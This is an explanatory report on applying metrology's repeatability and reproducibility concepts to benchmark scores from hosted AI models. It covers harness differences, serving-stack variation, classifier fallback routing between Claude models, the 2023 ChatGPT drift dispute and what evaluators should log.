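# Repeatability and reproducibility of evaluation results obtained from hosted AI models

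## What repeatability and reproducibility mean, and what a hosted model is

Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree when one laboratory makes them within a short time, using the same procedure and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely measurements from different laboratories agree. Both terms come from metrology, the science of measurement, and analytical chemists use them to judge whether two results differ by more than the measurement process alone would explain. People who evaluate AI models face the same question about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Many of the most capable models are hosted, meaning that users can reach them only by sending requests to a provider's servers.

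*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives two scores for Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model from Anthropic, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The model scored 45.9% with a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. A harness is the code that sends the questions to the model, runs any tools it calls and scores its answers.

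In this pair, the harness is the most likely cause of the difference. Two teams that knew less about each other's tests would have more possible causes to consider. They may have worded the prompts differently, allowed answers of different lengths, or used different rules to extract the final answer. They may have run their tests months apart, under a model name that the provider had meanwhile pointed at a newer version. Or they may have used the same setup and got different answers by chance. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends checking the sampling settings, the length budget, the answer extractor, the harness and the serving software, in that order, before attributing a surprising score to the model's capability. The advice rests partly on an experiment with Qwen3-14B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its scores varied by 56.1 percentage points across different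 ways of prompting and scoring, while mutually compatible ways agreed to within 2 points.

Few published results can be checked for this kind of disagreement, but it is common among those that can. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

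### The path of a request

To produce a score, the harness first takes a question from the benchmark and puts it in a prompt, sometimes with instructions and worked examples. It also sets parameters such as the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each next token (a word or word fragment). It then sends the request to an endpoint, which is a network address together with a model name. The name may refer to a snapshot, a dated version whose weights the provider describes as fixed, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point at a different snapshot at any time.

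The serving stack is the hardware and software behind the endpoint, between the request and the answer. Filters may inspect the request. A router sends it to a machine, which usually processes it in a batch with other customers' requests, at a numerical precision the provider has chosen. The machine may also reuse stored computation from earlier requests. These details affect results. In the experiments in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), changing the serving software shifted the reported score even when the model and benchmark stayed the same.

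The response comes back as text with some metadata. If the task calls for tools, the harness runs the command in the response, adds the output to the conversation and sends a new request. These steps may repeat dozens of times. The harness then extracts and grades the final answer to each question, and averages the grades over all questions. A run is one complete pass through the benchmark and yields one score.

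The evaluator's harness can log every byte it sends and receives, but the evaluator sees almost nothing of what happens in between. The response metadata typically gives the name of the model that answered, the reason the answer stopped and sometimes a "fingerprint", a code for the provider's configuration. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested how much these fields reveal. They sent 100 requests asking a model to rank ten candidates, and sent the same 100 again, byte for byte, the next day. Every metadata field matched, yet 22 of the 100 rankings had changed. Fingerprints from other providers helped little. One provider's took 19 values in a day without predicting which answers would agree, and another's stayed constant while about 12% of repeated rankings differed. Identical requests can therefore get different answers without the metadata showing it.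 A later section discusses why the answers differ.

### The terms of the International Vocabulary of Metrology

The standard definitions are in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains on behalf of eight international organisations. The current third edition dates from 2008, with corrections in 2012. Voting on a draft fourth edition, SIST's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), closed in July 2026. The draft keeps separate entries for all the terms below.

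The starting point is the measurand, which JCGM, in *2.3 measurand*, defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". An instrument can respond to a different quantity from the one intended. JCGM gives the example of a voltmeter that draws enough current to lower the voltage of the battery it is testing. Similarly, an evaluator who intends to measure whether a model can solve a problem, but cuts its answers off after 2,000 tokens, is measuring whether the model can solve it within that limit.

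JCGM's *2.15 measurement precision* defines precision as the closeness of agreement between values obtained by "replicate measurements on the same or similar objects under specified conditions". People usually express it as a standard deviation, so a larger number means poorer precision. The definition leaves the conditions open, so a precision figure is meaningless unless its conditions are stated. The VIM names three sets of conditions, and *Precision*, a glossary page for geoanalysts, illustrates them with a laboratory that measures rock by X-ray fluorescence. The last row of the table applies the terms to a hosted model.

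| | Repeatability | Intermediate precision | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | one, with the same operators | one; operators may change | several, with different operators |
| Time | short | extended | no set limit |
| Equipment and procedure | same measuring system, same procedure | same procedure; calibrations and measuring systems may change | different measuring systems, possibly different procedures |
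| X-ray laboratory | replicates over an afternoon | replicates over six months | ten other laboratories measure the same material |
| Hosted model | one evaluator makes several runs in a day with one harness | the same evaluator repeats the runs over months | several evaluators make runs from their own set-ups |

Repeatability is the most flattering of the three, because so little has had the chance to change.

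The other main authority is ISO 5725, the International Organization for Standardization's series on the accuracy of measurement methods. Its definitions are close to the VIM's but stricter in two places. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the series, requires all laboratories to use the same method under reproducibility conditions, while the VIM lets procedures differ. It also requires "identical" objects, while the VIM accepts "similar" ones. The scores of 45.9% and 55.4% could therefore count as a crude observation of reproducibility under the VIM but not under ISO 5725, because two harnesses that handle tools, retries and stopping differently are two methods. Anyone who quotes a reproducibility figure for a hosted model needs to say which conditions varied and which stayed the same, as the VIM recommends.

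### The basic model and the factor 2.8

ISO 5725 treats every result as a sum. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003), which reprints the 1994 first edition in full, has it as

y = m + B + e

Here y is a single result, such as the score from one run. The general mean, m, is the value around which results from many laboratories centre for this object and method. The laboratory component, B, is constant within one laboratory under repeatability conditions but varies between laboratories. The random error, e, varies with every measurement.

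B and e vary independently, so their variances add. Write s_r for the standard deviation of e, s_L for the standard deviation of B between laboratories, and s_R for the standard deviation of results from different laboratories. Then

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The model uses one s_r, averaged over laboratories, because ISO assumes that a well-standardised method gives about the same repeatability in every competent laboratory.

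A benchmark score fits this scheme fairly well. ISO 5725 covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, but it allows that value to be calculated from many observations. Although the answer to one question is usually just right or wrong, the percentage correct over several hundred questions is a single value and close enough to continuous for this purpose.

ISO 5725 converts standard deviations into limits, which makes it easier to judge whether the gap between two scores means anything. Part 6, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' 2003 edition, explains the conversion. If two independent results each have standard deviation s, their difference has variance s² + s² = 2s², and so standard deviation s√2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the difference falls within 1.96 × s√2 of zero 95% of the time. The limit is therefore 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s, which ISO rounds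 to 2.8s to give non-statisticians a rule of thumb. The repeatability limit is 2.8 s_r and the reproducibility limit is 2.8 s_R.

In a hypothetical case where s_r is 1.5 percentage points and s_L is 2.0 points, s_R = √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points, the repeatability limit is 4.2 points and the reproducibility limit is 7.0 points. A 6-point gap between two runs by the same evaluator on the same afternoon would be a sign that something had gone wrong, but the same gap between two evaluators would be unremarkable.

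The rule applies to two single results. Comparing the highest and lowest of several results requires a larger factor: 3.3 for three results, 3.6 for four and 4.5 for ten. With s_r at 1.5 points, ten runs could span 6.75 points before the range became suspect. The 95% is also approximate, because it assumes that the standard deviations are well known. According to the 1994 text, the true probability may be considerably different when fewer than 30 laboratories took part in estimating them, and even ten independent evaluators would be unusual in an AI evaluation study. ISO calls a difference beyond the limit "suspect", which justifies investigating it but little more.

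### Precision is separate from trueness

Repeatability and reproducibility do not show whether a score is right. ISO uses "trueness" for how close the long-run average is to a true value, "bias" for the difference between the two, and "accuracy" for trueness and precision together. The 1994 text illustrates bias with a method for measuring sulphur that consistently fails to extract all the sulphur from the sample. Every laboratory that follows the method gets a low result, even though their results may agree closely with each other.

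Answer extraction can fail in the same way. If a harness recognises an answer only when it follows the words "final answer", a model that phrases its conclusions differently will score low in every run and for every evaluator who uses that harness. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, defensible alternative scoring rules changed scores by up to 70 points on tasks that involve identifying which group carried out an attack. Repeating the run with the same rules would not reveal such a difference, because it is part of m.

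For most benchmarks, trueness is hard to define. ISO 5725 assesses it against a reference value from outside the method, such as a certified material. The 1994 text acknowledges that for many properties "the notion of an independent true value does not apply" because the method itself defines the level. A score on SWE-bench Pro is one such property. Parts of the procedure can still be checked against a reference. For example, experts can mark a sample of transcripts by hand to reveal bias in an automatic scorer. For the score as a whole, though, an evaluator can usually estimate little beyond precision.

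### The other meaning of "reproducibility"

Machine learning researchers often use "reproducible" differently, to mean that someone else can run the original code on the original data and get the same number. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, collected rival definitions and found some of them directly opposed. The computer scientist Chris Drummond, for example, called rerunning an experiment in exactly the same way mere replicability, and kept "reproducibility" for reaching the same result by different means.

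The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines a result as reproducible if a different team obtains it with the original authors' artefacts, and replicable if the team obtains it with artefacts it developed independently. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which attempts to repeat published studies of hosted models, adopts these definitions but reports that the work fits neither. The models had changed since the original studies, so the measuring conditions were no longer the same, but the team had not developed its own artefacts.

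In the metrological sense, defined in the VIM, reproducibility is a quantity, whereas rerunning code is a test that a result passes or fails. Belz gives the example of a program that grades essays, with a published score of 0.726. Several teams tried to repeat that score, most of them with the original code, and the eight scores on record ranged from 0.680 to 0.732. The published score fails the rerunning test, but the scores also give a reproducibility of about 3.8% of the mean, which readers can compare with the size of the improvements that papers in the field report.

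With a hosted model, a result can be reproducible in one sense but not the other. If an evaluator publishes the harness and the saved answers, anyone can recompute the score exactly. This can expose scoring errors, but it involves no new requests to the model, so it doesn't show what a second set of requests would have produced. From here on, "reproducibility" has the VIM's meaning. The two fields have not yet agreed on terminology. At JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), its working group on measurement uncertainty reported that a workshop on AI had identified the need for terms that both fields recognise.

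### What is the instrument, and what is the object?

To apply these terms, an evaluator has to decide which parts of the set-up are the measuring instrument and which are the test object. Usually the benchmark and the harness are the instrument, and the model as served is the test object. Variation in the harness is then measurement error, while variation in the served model is a property of the test object.

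Evaluators often use another language model to grade essays, plans or conversations, which makes that grader part of the measuring instrument. If the grader is also hosted, it runs on somebody else's servers and can change without notice. Zhu and Zhang ran into this problem. Before starting their study, they required their grading model to return the same ranking for at least 99% of repeated requests. It did so for 78%, and they stopped the study.

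Graders also disagree with one another. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares the rates of unsafe answers that different safety benchmarks produce. Those rates had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the grader changed and the prompts stayed the same, compared with 0.099 when the prompts changed and the grader stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of grader deserves at least as much care as the choice of prompts.

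The same endpoint can be either the object being measured or the instrument that measures it. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), hosted models are the instrument, judging whether regulatory documents meet given criteria. The authors sent 70 prompts ten times each to 14 commercial deployments, a deployment being a model reached by a particular route. No deployment returned identical output for every prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict. All of this variation is instrument error, whereas part of it would be a property of the object if the models themselves were under test.

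### The premise behind the formulas

According to the scope of ISO's 2023 standard, the definitions of trueness and precision presuppose that every laboratory measures the identical item "in exactly the same way" and that someone has the process under control. With a hosted model, each of these conditions can fail.

The requirement that every laboratory measure an identical item is the hardest to meet with a hosted model. In a chemical trial, an organiser prepares one batch of material and sends out samples, which must be identical on dispatch and stay so until the laboratories measure them. With a hosted model, each laboratory sends its requests to whatever the provider is running at that moment. An alias may have moved to a new snapshot, and even a fixed snapshot guarantees only the weights, since providers alter the serving stack around them. Results can also depend on how the model is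 accessed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann et al., 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface and through their public chat products, and found that accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the programming interface. Belz describes an older case of an object that changed while its catalogue number stayed the same. Early records put the weight of a metal neck ring at the British Museum at 92 grams, and later ones put it at about 87, after conservators had cleaned off dirt and corrosion.

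Evaluators can mostly repeat a test "in exactly the same way" because they write the harness, but they depend on the provider to honour some settings. In the study of medical documents, eight of the 14 deployments rejected a temperature of zero, the usual request for the least random answers, and four others accepted it but, according to the provider's documentation, ignored it. Zhu and Zhang found that one model overran a documented cap on answer length 39-fold.

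Two organisations each control part of the process, and the provider's part includes load, batching and caching. Caching bears on ISO 5725's requirement that results be independent, which the 1994 text explains as meaning that no earlier result on the same or a similar object has influenced them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes a score from an endpoint with caching as a sample from a distribution that depends partly on serving history, and that history can include an evaluator's own previous run.

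The calculation still produces a result when the premise fails. If a provider changes the model between one laboratory's runs and the next laboratory's, the effect is included in B and looks like a difference between laboratories. If the change happens between two runs in the same laboratory, the effect is included in e and looks like noise.

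## Deciding what the result is a result about

Whether a provider's change counts as measurement error or as a real change in the object being measured depends on which quantity the evaluator set out to measure. For example, "Claude Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond" could describe at least three figures. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Fable 5 is a model that Anthropic released in June 2026 with filters that stop it answering on some sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 94.1% for the same weights without the filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the testing firm Vals AI, both with the filters on. The score was 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when every blocked question counted as wrong.

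All three can be right, because the definition of what is being measured leaves out detail. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) adopts the principle from metrology that a quantity defined this way has no single true value. Here, the missing detail accounts for a difference of nearly 40 points.

### Three measurands

An evaluator of a hosted model can choose to measure the fixed weights, a named snapshot as served during a stated period, or the product as users experience it over time.

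| Measurand | Claims it supports | What counts as error | What counts as real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, with stated prompts, settings and tools | What the trained model can do, including for someone who steals the weights or gets round the filters | Filters, answers from another model, numerical precision, batching, chance in sampling | New weights only |
| Snapshot as served, through one route between two dates | What a developer using that name and route in that period would have got | Chance in sampling, passing effects of load and batching | New weights, and lasting changes to filters, precision or routing |
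| Product over time, under the name that users see | Whether the service got better or worse for its customers | Chance, and an unrepresentative choice of days, accounts or questions | Almost anything the provider alters, including where an alias points |

Evaluators should decide whether to test a model with or without its filters based on the claim they want to make. Suppose a safety policy limits how much a model may help with building a weapon. If the worry is theft of the weights, a score measured with the filters on is no use, because blocked questions lower the score without changing what the model can do. A company deciding whether to buy access needs a score measured with the filters on, because it will only ever use the model that way, and a score without them would make the service look better than it is.

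For its system card, Anthropic tested Fable 5 to show what general users get, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, to show underlying capability. It labelled each result accordingly. The scores were nearly the same on SWE-bench Pro (80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%.

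Outside evaluators can seldom measure the weights directly, since only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5. Usually the strongest claim they can defend is about the snapshot as served, and that claim needs a start date, an end date and an access route. If the provider changes a filter halfway through the period, the evaluator should split the period and report two scores, because a single average would combine results from two different systems. A claim about the product over time needs runs spread across that time, since fifty runs on one afternoon give a precise figure for that afternoon but almost no information about the year. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that accuracy was higher through the programming interface than in chat products, so tests through the interface alone would overestimate the accuracy that chat users get.

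### The problem of an unstable object

A serious objection to borrowing the formulas for s_r and s_R from chemistry is that they count a provider's changes to the model as imprecision. Two laboratories may get different scores because each correctly measured a different version of the model, and a reproducibility figure calculated from those scores would depend partly on when the provider released updates.

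The earlier hypothetical case had s_r at 1.5 points, s_L at 2.0 and a reproducibility limit of 7.0. If the laboratories had tested in different months, and changes to the served model had added independent variation with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, the spread between laboratories would have been √(2.0² + 1.5² + 3.0²) = 3.9 points and the limit 10.9. Anyone who treated 10.9 as a property of the method would dismiss a 9-point gap between two laboratories testing on the same day, although that gap exceeds 7.0 and should be investigated.

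Chemists have ways to handle samples that change over time. Iodine-131, a radioactive isotope used in medicine, loses half its activity in about eight days, so two laboratories that measure the same sample eight days apart should get results that differ by a factor of two. This difference does not count as poor reproducibility, because the measurand is the activity at a stated time, and each laboratory corrects its result to that time. When a sample degrades less predictably, the organiser of a trial can set a deadline for measurements, store the material cold, and test some of it at the start and end. If the two sets of results agree within the repeatability of the method, the organiser treats the sample as stable for that period.

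Stating a time applies fully to hosted models, but testing stability applies only in part. An evaluator can run the same questions at the beginning and end of the period and compare the scores, but agreement rules out only changes big enough to detect. With a repeatability limit of 4.2 points, a single run at each end could easily miss a 3-point drop. It would also miss a change that the provider made and reversed between the runs. A later section covers more sensitive tests.

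Other parts of the chemist's practice have no counterpart in evaluating hosted models. A chemist can correct a late result for radioactive decay, which follows a known law, but a provider's updates follow no law that an evaluator could use to convert an October score into a June one. An outside evaluator also can't keep a copy of the model to test again later, as a chemist can with a spare sample. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that finished collecting data from fifteen hosted models on 11 June 2026. A check of the same endpoints on 17 August found that the provider had retired ten of them.

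Two laboratories that test the same model name on the same day may still be testing different systems if they use different platforms. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* records an update to the biology filter on 6 August 2026. The update reached Anthropic's own platforms first and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later.

The reply from chemistry therefore works for scores collected over a short, dated period through a stated route, where the usual formulas mean roughly what they do for a sample of rock. It is much weaker for scores taken months apart, because a difference between them could reflect imprecision or real change, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

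### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

An early argument about changes in a hosted model depended largely on this choice of measurand. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. They sent the same questions to both versions of each model through OpenAI's API, at a temperature of 0.1. The tasks included arithmetic, medical exam questions and writing code.

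The result that drew the most attention came from asking whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts that headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that every number in the test was prime (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*). By their account, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in the model's usual guess had looked like a severe loss of ability. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). They also argued more broadly that capability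 is different from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in the long, expensive first stage of training, and later fine-tuning changes how it responds to a given prompt. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, which is enough to score about 50% without any mathematics. It had also stopped showing its work, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

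The March score of 84.0% is harder to interpret. It beats the 50% that a model would get by always answering "prime". But about two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range tested are divisible by 2 or 5, so a model that labelled only those as composite and everything else as prime would also score about 84%. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. This is some evidence of real calculation, but eight answers are a small sample.

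Chen and colleagues were right about the snapshot as served, since a developer who moved from the March version to the June version with the same prompts would have seen a large and real change. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the test could not show a loss of capability in the weights. One fixed prompt suited one version better than the other, which is measurement error if capability is what is being measured. The study's evidence about the product over time was indirect, because the team compared two dated snapshots that were available side by side and did not follow one service through its changes. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

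### When another model answers

The ChatGPT study could at least assume that each answer came from the model it had requested. Under routing, a different model may answer. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes an arrangement in which Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 when a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. Anthropic told users whenever this happened, and said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

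According to the system card, the outcome also depended on how the model was accessed. Anthropic's apps switched models automatically, while the API returned a refusal unless the developer had opted in to the fallback. The same question sent under the same model name could therefore produce an answer from Fable 5, an answer from Opus 4.8, or no answer.

A score with fallback describes a mixture. If the classifier flags a share p of the questions, then

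score = (1 − p) × (Fable's accuracy on unflagged questions) + p × (Opus's accuracy on flagged questions)

On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. If the tasks in those trials were typical of the benchmark, Fable 5's expected score would be 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%. Anthropic measured 84.3%.

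The 84.3% score is for two models and a classifier working together, whatever caused the shortfall of 2.6 points. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when it took over a task halfway through. Chance could also explain the shortfall. Each score came from 445 trials, and treating these as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 2.1 points. The system card does not explain the gap.

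If Vals AI's two GPQA scores come from the same set of answers, the 37.6-point difference between them consists entirely of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 had been blocked. These make up two in every five of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. The choice of scoring rule barely changed Vals AI's overall index, which averages many benchmarks (75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without), so routing can still matter in a particular subject when the overall score is stable.

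A mixed score also puts bounds on what the named model could have scored by itself. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. How Fable 5 would have answered those questions is unknown. If Opus 4.8 got them all right and Fable 5 would have got them all wrong, Fable 5's unaided score would be 44%. In the reverse case, it would be 62%. These extremes are unlikely, but more runs would not narrow the range, because its width depends only on the share of questions that went to the fallback.

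The value of p depends on the questions as well as on the provider. Fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions but in about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, which contains more science than most conversations do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, where a model must reconstruct a program from its compiled form, so a "Fable 5" score on that benchmark would have been a score for Opus 4.8.

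The provider can change the mixture of models without changing any model's weights. By October 2026, Anthropic's help page listed Opus 5 as the usual fallback for biology requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 could hand biology requests to Opus 5, but Opus 5 had no fallback for them.

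Evaluators could at least separate the answers by model in this case. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that each response through the programming interface names the model that answered, and a usage record shows which models handled the turn. An evaluator can then report p, the score on unflagged questions and the score under each rule for the rest. The classifier's selection makes the unflagged subset easier or harder than the full set, so the score on it is comparable only with other models' scores on the same subset.

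Interventions that leave no such record are worse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard of this kind for requests about developing frontier AI models. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that it would limit the model's effectiveness without notifying the user. While it was in place, an evaluator working on those subjects could not have counted the affected answers. After protests, Anthropic replaced it within days with a visible fallback, and the system card's list of corrections records the change.

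### Retesting old findings on new models

A study can also openly change which models its result is about, by repeating an old experiment on newer ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect across release dates, then compared the trend's value at the end of September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

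By that measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% had become stronger. Many of the expired findings were errors that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters. In one 2023 study, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invented any.

These figures don't measure reproducibility, so they aren't evidence of a reproducibility crisis. The VIM's definition requires the same or similar objects, and whether a 2026 model is similar to GPT-3.5 in its tendency to invent references was the question being tested. The figure of 55% can be correct for GPT-3.5 without being a good guide to its successors. But if the original study had made a mistake and the true rate had been 5%, newer models would give the same low rates. To tell these cases apart, someone would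 have to run the test on GPT-3.5 again.

The retest examines how far a finding extends beyond the models that produced it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) calls this "claim currency", or how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models and the systems around them have changed. "This snapshot achieved 68% in May" stays true, whereas "Large language models achieve 68%" is a present-tense claim about a changing population and may stop being true. The difference matters even on the day of publication. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results came out.

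### A repeatable test of the wrong thing

Even if the measurand is clearly chosen and kept fixed, a benchmark may not measure the property in its title. This is a question of validity, which repeated runs cannot answer. *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes Stanford research on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that deliberately leave out the information needed to answer. A biased model that spots the trick will choose "don't know" and look fair, while an unbiased model that misses it will look biased. The score therefore partly measures reading comprehension, even though it could be very consistent across runs.

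In the prime-number test, a model that always answers "composite" has perfect repeatability (s_r = 0). It scores 0% on a set of primes and 50% on a balanced set on every run, but neither score shows whether the model could work out the answer if asked differently.

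## Recording the conditions and keeping the evidence

An outside evaluator cannot keep a copy of a hosted model, so the record of each run should let someone else repeat that run as closely as the provider allows. If the repeat gives a different score, the record should also help narrow down the causes.

The list below draws mainly on two sources. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of the tested model and any grading model, and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings. Zhu and Zhang log every attempt, including failed ones, in a file that their software can add to but not edit.

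| Group | Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator controls | Prompts exactly as sent, with worked examples and tool descriptions | Small changes in wording can move a score |
| | Model name requested, platform and dates | One name can lead to different systems |
| | Temperature, other sampling settings, seed, reasoning effort | They affect how much chance and how much working go into an answer |
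| | Token limits, time limits, retry rules | A truncated answer usually counts as wrong, and a retry is an extra attempt |
| | Harness version and the software it depends on | A library update can change what the harness sends |
| | Scoring code; grading model with its prompt and settings | They are part of the measuring instrument |
| The provider reports | Model name returned with each response | It can reveal a moved alias or a fallback model |
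| | Fingerprint, even when empty | A new value may point to a changed configuration |
| | Reason the answer stopped, token counts | They separate a finished answer from one that a limit or filter cut off |
| | Service tier, request ID, rate-limit headers, error codes | They give hints about load and let the provider trace a request |
| Outsiders cannot see | Batching and load | They can change the answer to an identical request |
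| | Numerical precision and hardware | Cheaper arithmetic can make a model worse |
| | Hidden prompts and filters | They change behaviour while the weights stay the same |

The accurate entry for the last group is usually "unknown". Zhu and Zhang's reporting checklist includes "unmeasured" as a possible answer, which is better than a blank that readers may take to mean "normal".

### Settings that do not do what they say

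Evaluators generally agree that the prompt should be recorded. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had models label business texts and found that choices such as the phrasing of the prompt or the model used could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Evaluators are more likely to forget to record the settings they left at their defaults.

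OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives the default reasoning effort for several models. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning, earlier reasoning models default to medium, and GPT-5 Pro accepts only high. An evaluator who left the setting blank would be comparing GPT-5 with reasoning to GPT-5.1 without it, and the configuration file would look the same for both. Some settings cannot be changed. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* describe Claude Fable 5.2 as having "always-on" adaptive thinking. The record should give the value that applied and note whether the evaluator chose it.

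Account settings can also affect how a request is processed. OpenAI processes each request according to a service tier, and if the request does not name one, OpenAI uses the tier in the customer's project settings. Two laboratories can therefore send identical requests and have them processed differently. When a request does name a tier, the response includes the tier OpenAI used, which may not be the one requested.

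A configuration file also records only what the evaluator meant to send. In one of Zhu and Zhang's sessions, all 100 requests returned responses, but none contained a usable ranking. Reasoning was turned off in the configuration, but that setting was never included in the requests, so the model reasoned until it hit the token limit every time. To catch this kind of error, an evaluator has to log the request as it leaves the machine.

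Even a correctly sent parameter may not have the documented effect. Zhu and Zhang made 270 calls to test how four providers handled requests and found four contradictions between documentation and behaviour. Providers rejected two fields that the documentation described as silently ignored: the seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, and a type of response format. One model overran the cap on answer length 39-fold, and a response field that should have held a value came back empty. Separately, one provider refused a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6. Evaluators should therefore test each setting that matters on the model in question and record whether the provider accepted, rejected or ignored it.

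The record of a run can also become unreliable after the run ends. Nineteen of Zhu and Zhang's early runs pointed to configuration files stored elsewhere on their computers, and some of those files later changed. Zhu and Zhang found no sign that the results were wrong, but they could no longer prove which settings had applied, so they treat every conclusion from those runs as exploratory. Copying the configuration into the results folder would have prevented this.

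### Hints about what the provider hides

Some of the reported fields help with diagnosis. OpenAI's interface gives the stop reason as "length" when a response hit the token limit and "content_filter" when a filter removed content. Both responses may score zero, but the first suggests that the limit was too low, while the second suggests a change in the object under test, or at least in its filters. The token counts include reasoning tokens that the user may never see, so a sudden drop in the counts is worth investigating even if accuracy has not changed. OpenAI also recommends logging the request ID in each response's headers because its support staff can use it to trace a problem.

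Load is harder to infer. One provider that Zhu and Zhang tested published its rate limits precisely enough to predict which call it would refuse first, while two others returned no rate-limit information.

The International Network's guide warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state because of reduced numerical precision, software bugs or a misconfigured prompt template. It suggests comparing a small trial run with the developer's published score and investigating any large gap. This check would catch a badly broken endpoint, but a moderate gap would be hard to interpret, since the same model's scores on SWE-bench Pro differed by almost ten points between two harnesses.

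Hidden prompts are a smaller problem if they stay fixed. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated version of the GPT-5 chat model for research. The user accepted that OpenAI might keep its own instructions to the model secret, as long as the model's behaviour would not "change out from under published results". This is reasonable for anyone measuring a snapshot as served, because a constant prompt is part of the test object even if it is secret. If the prompt changes during the evaluation, the results come from two different test objects.

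### What a model name promises

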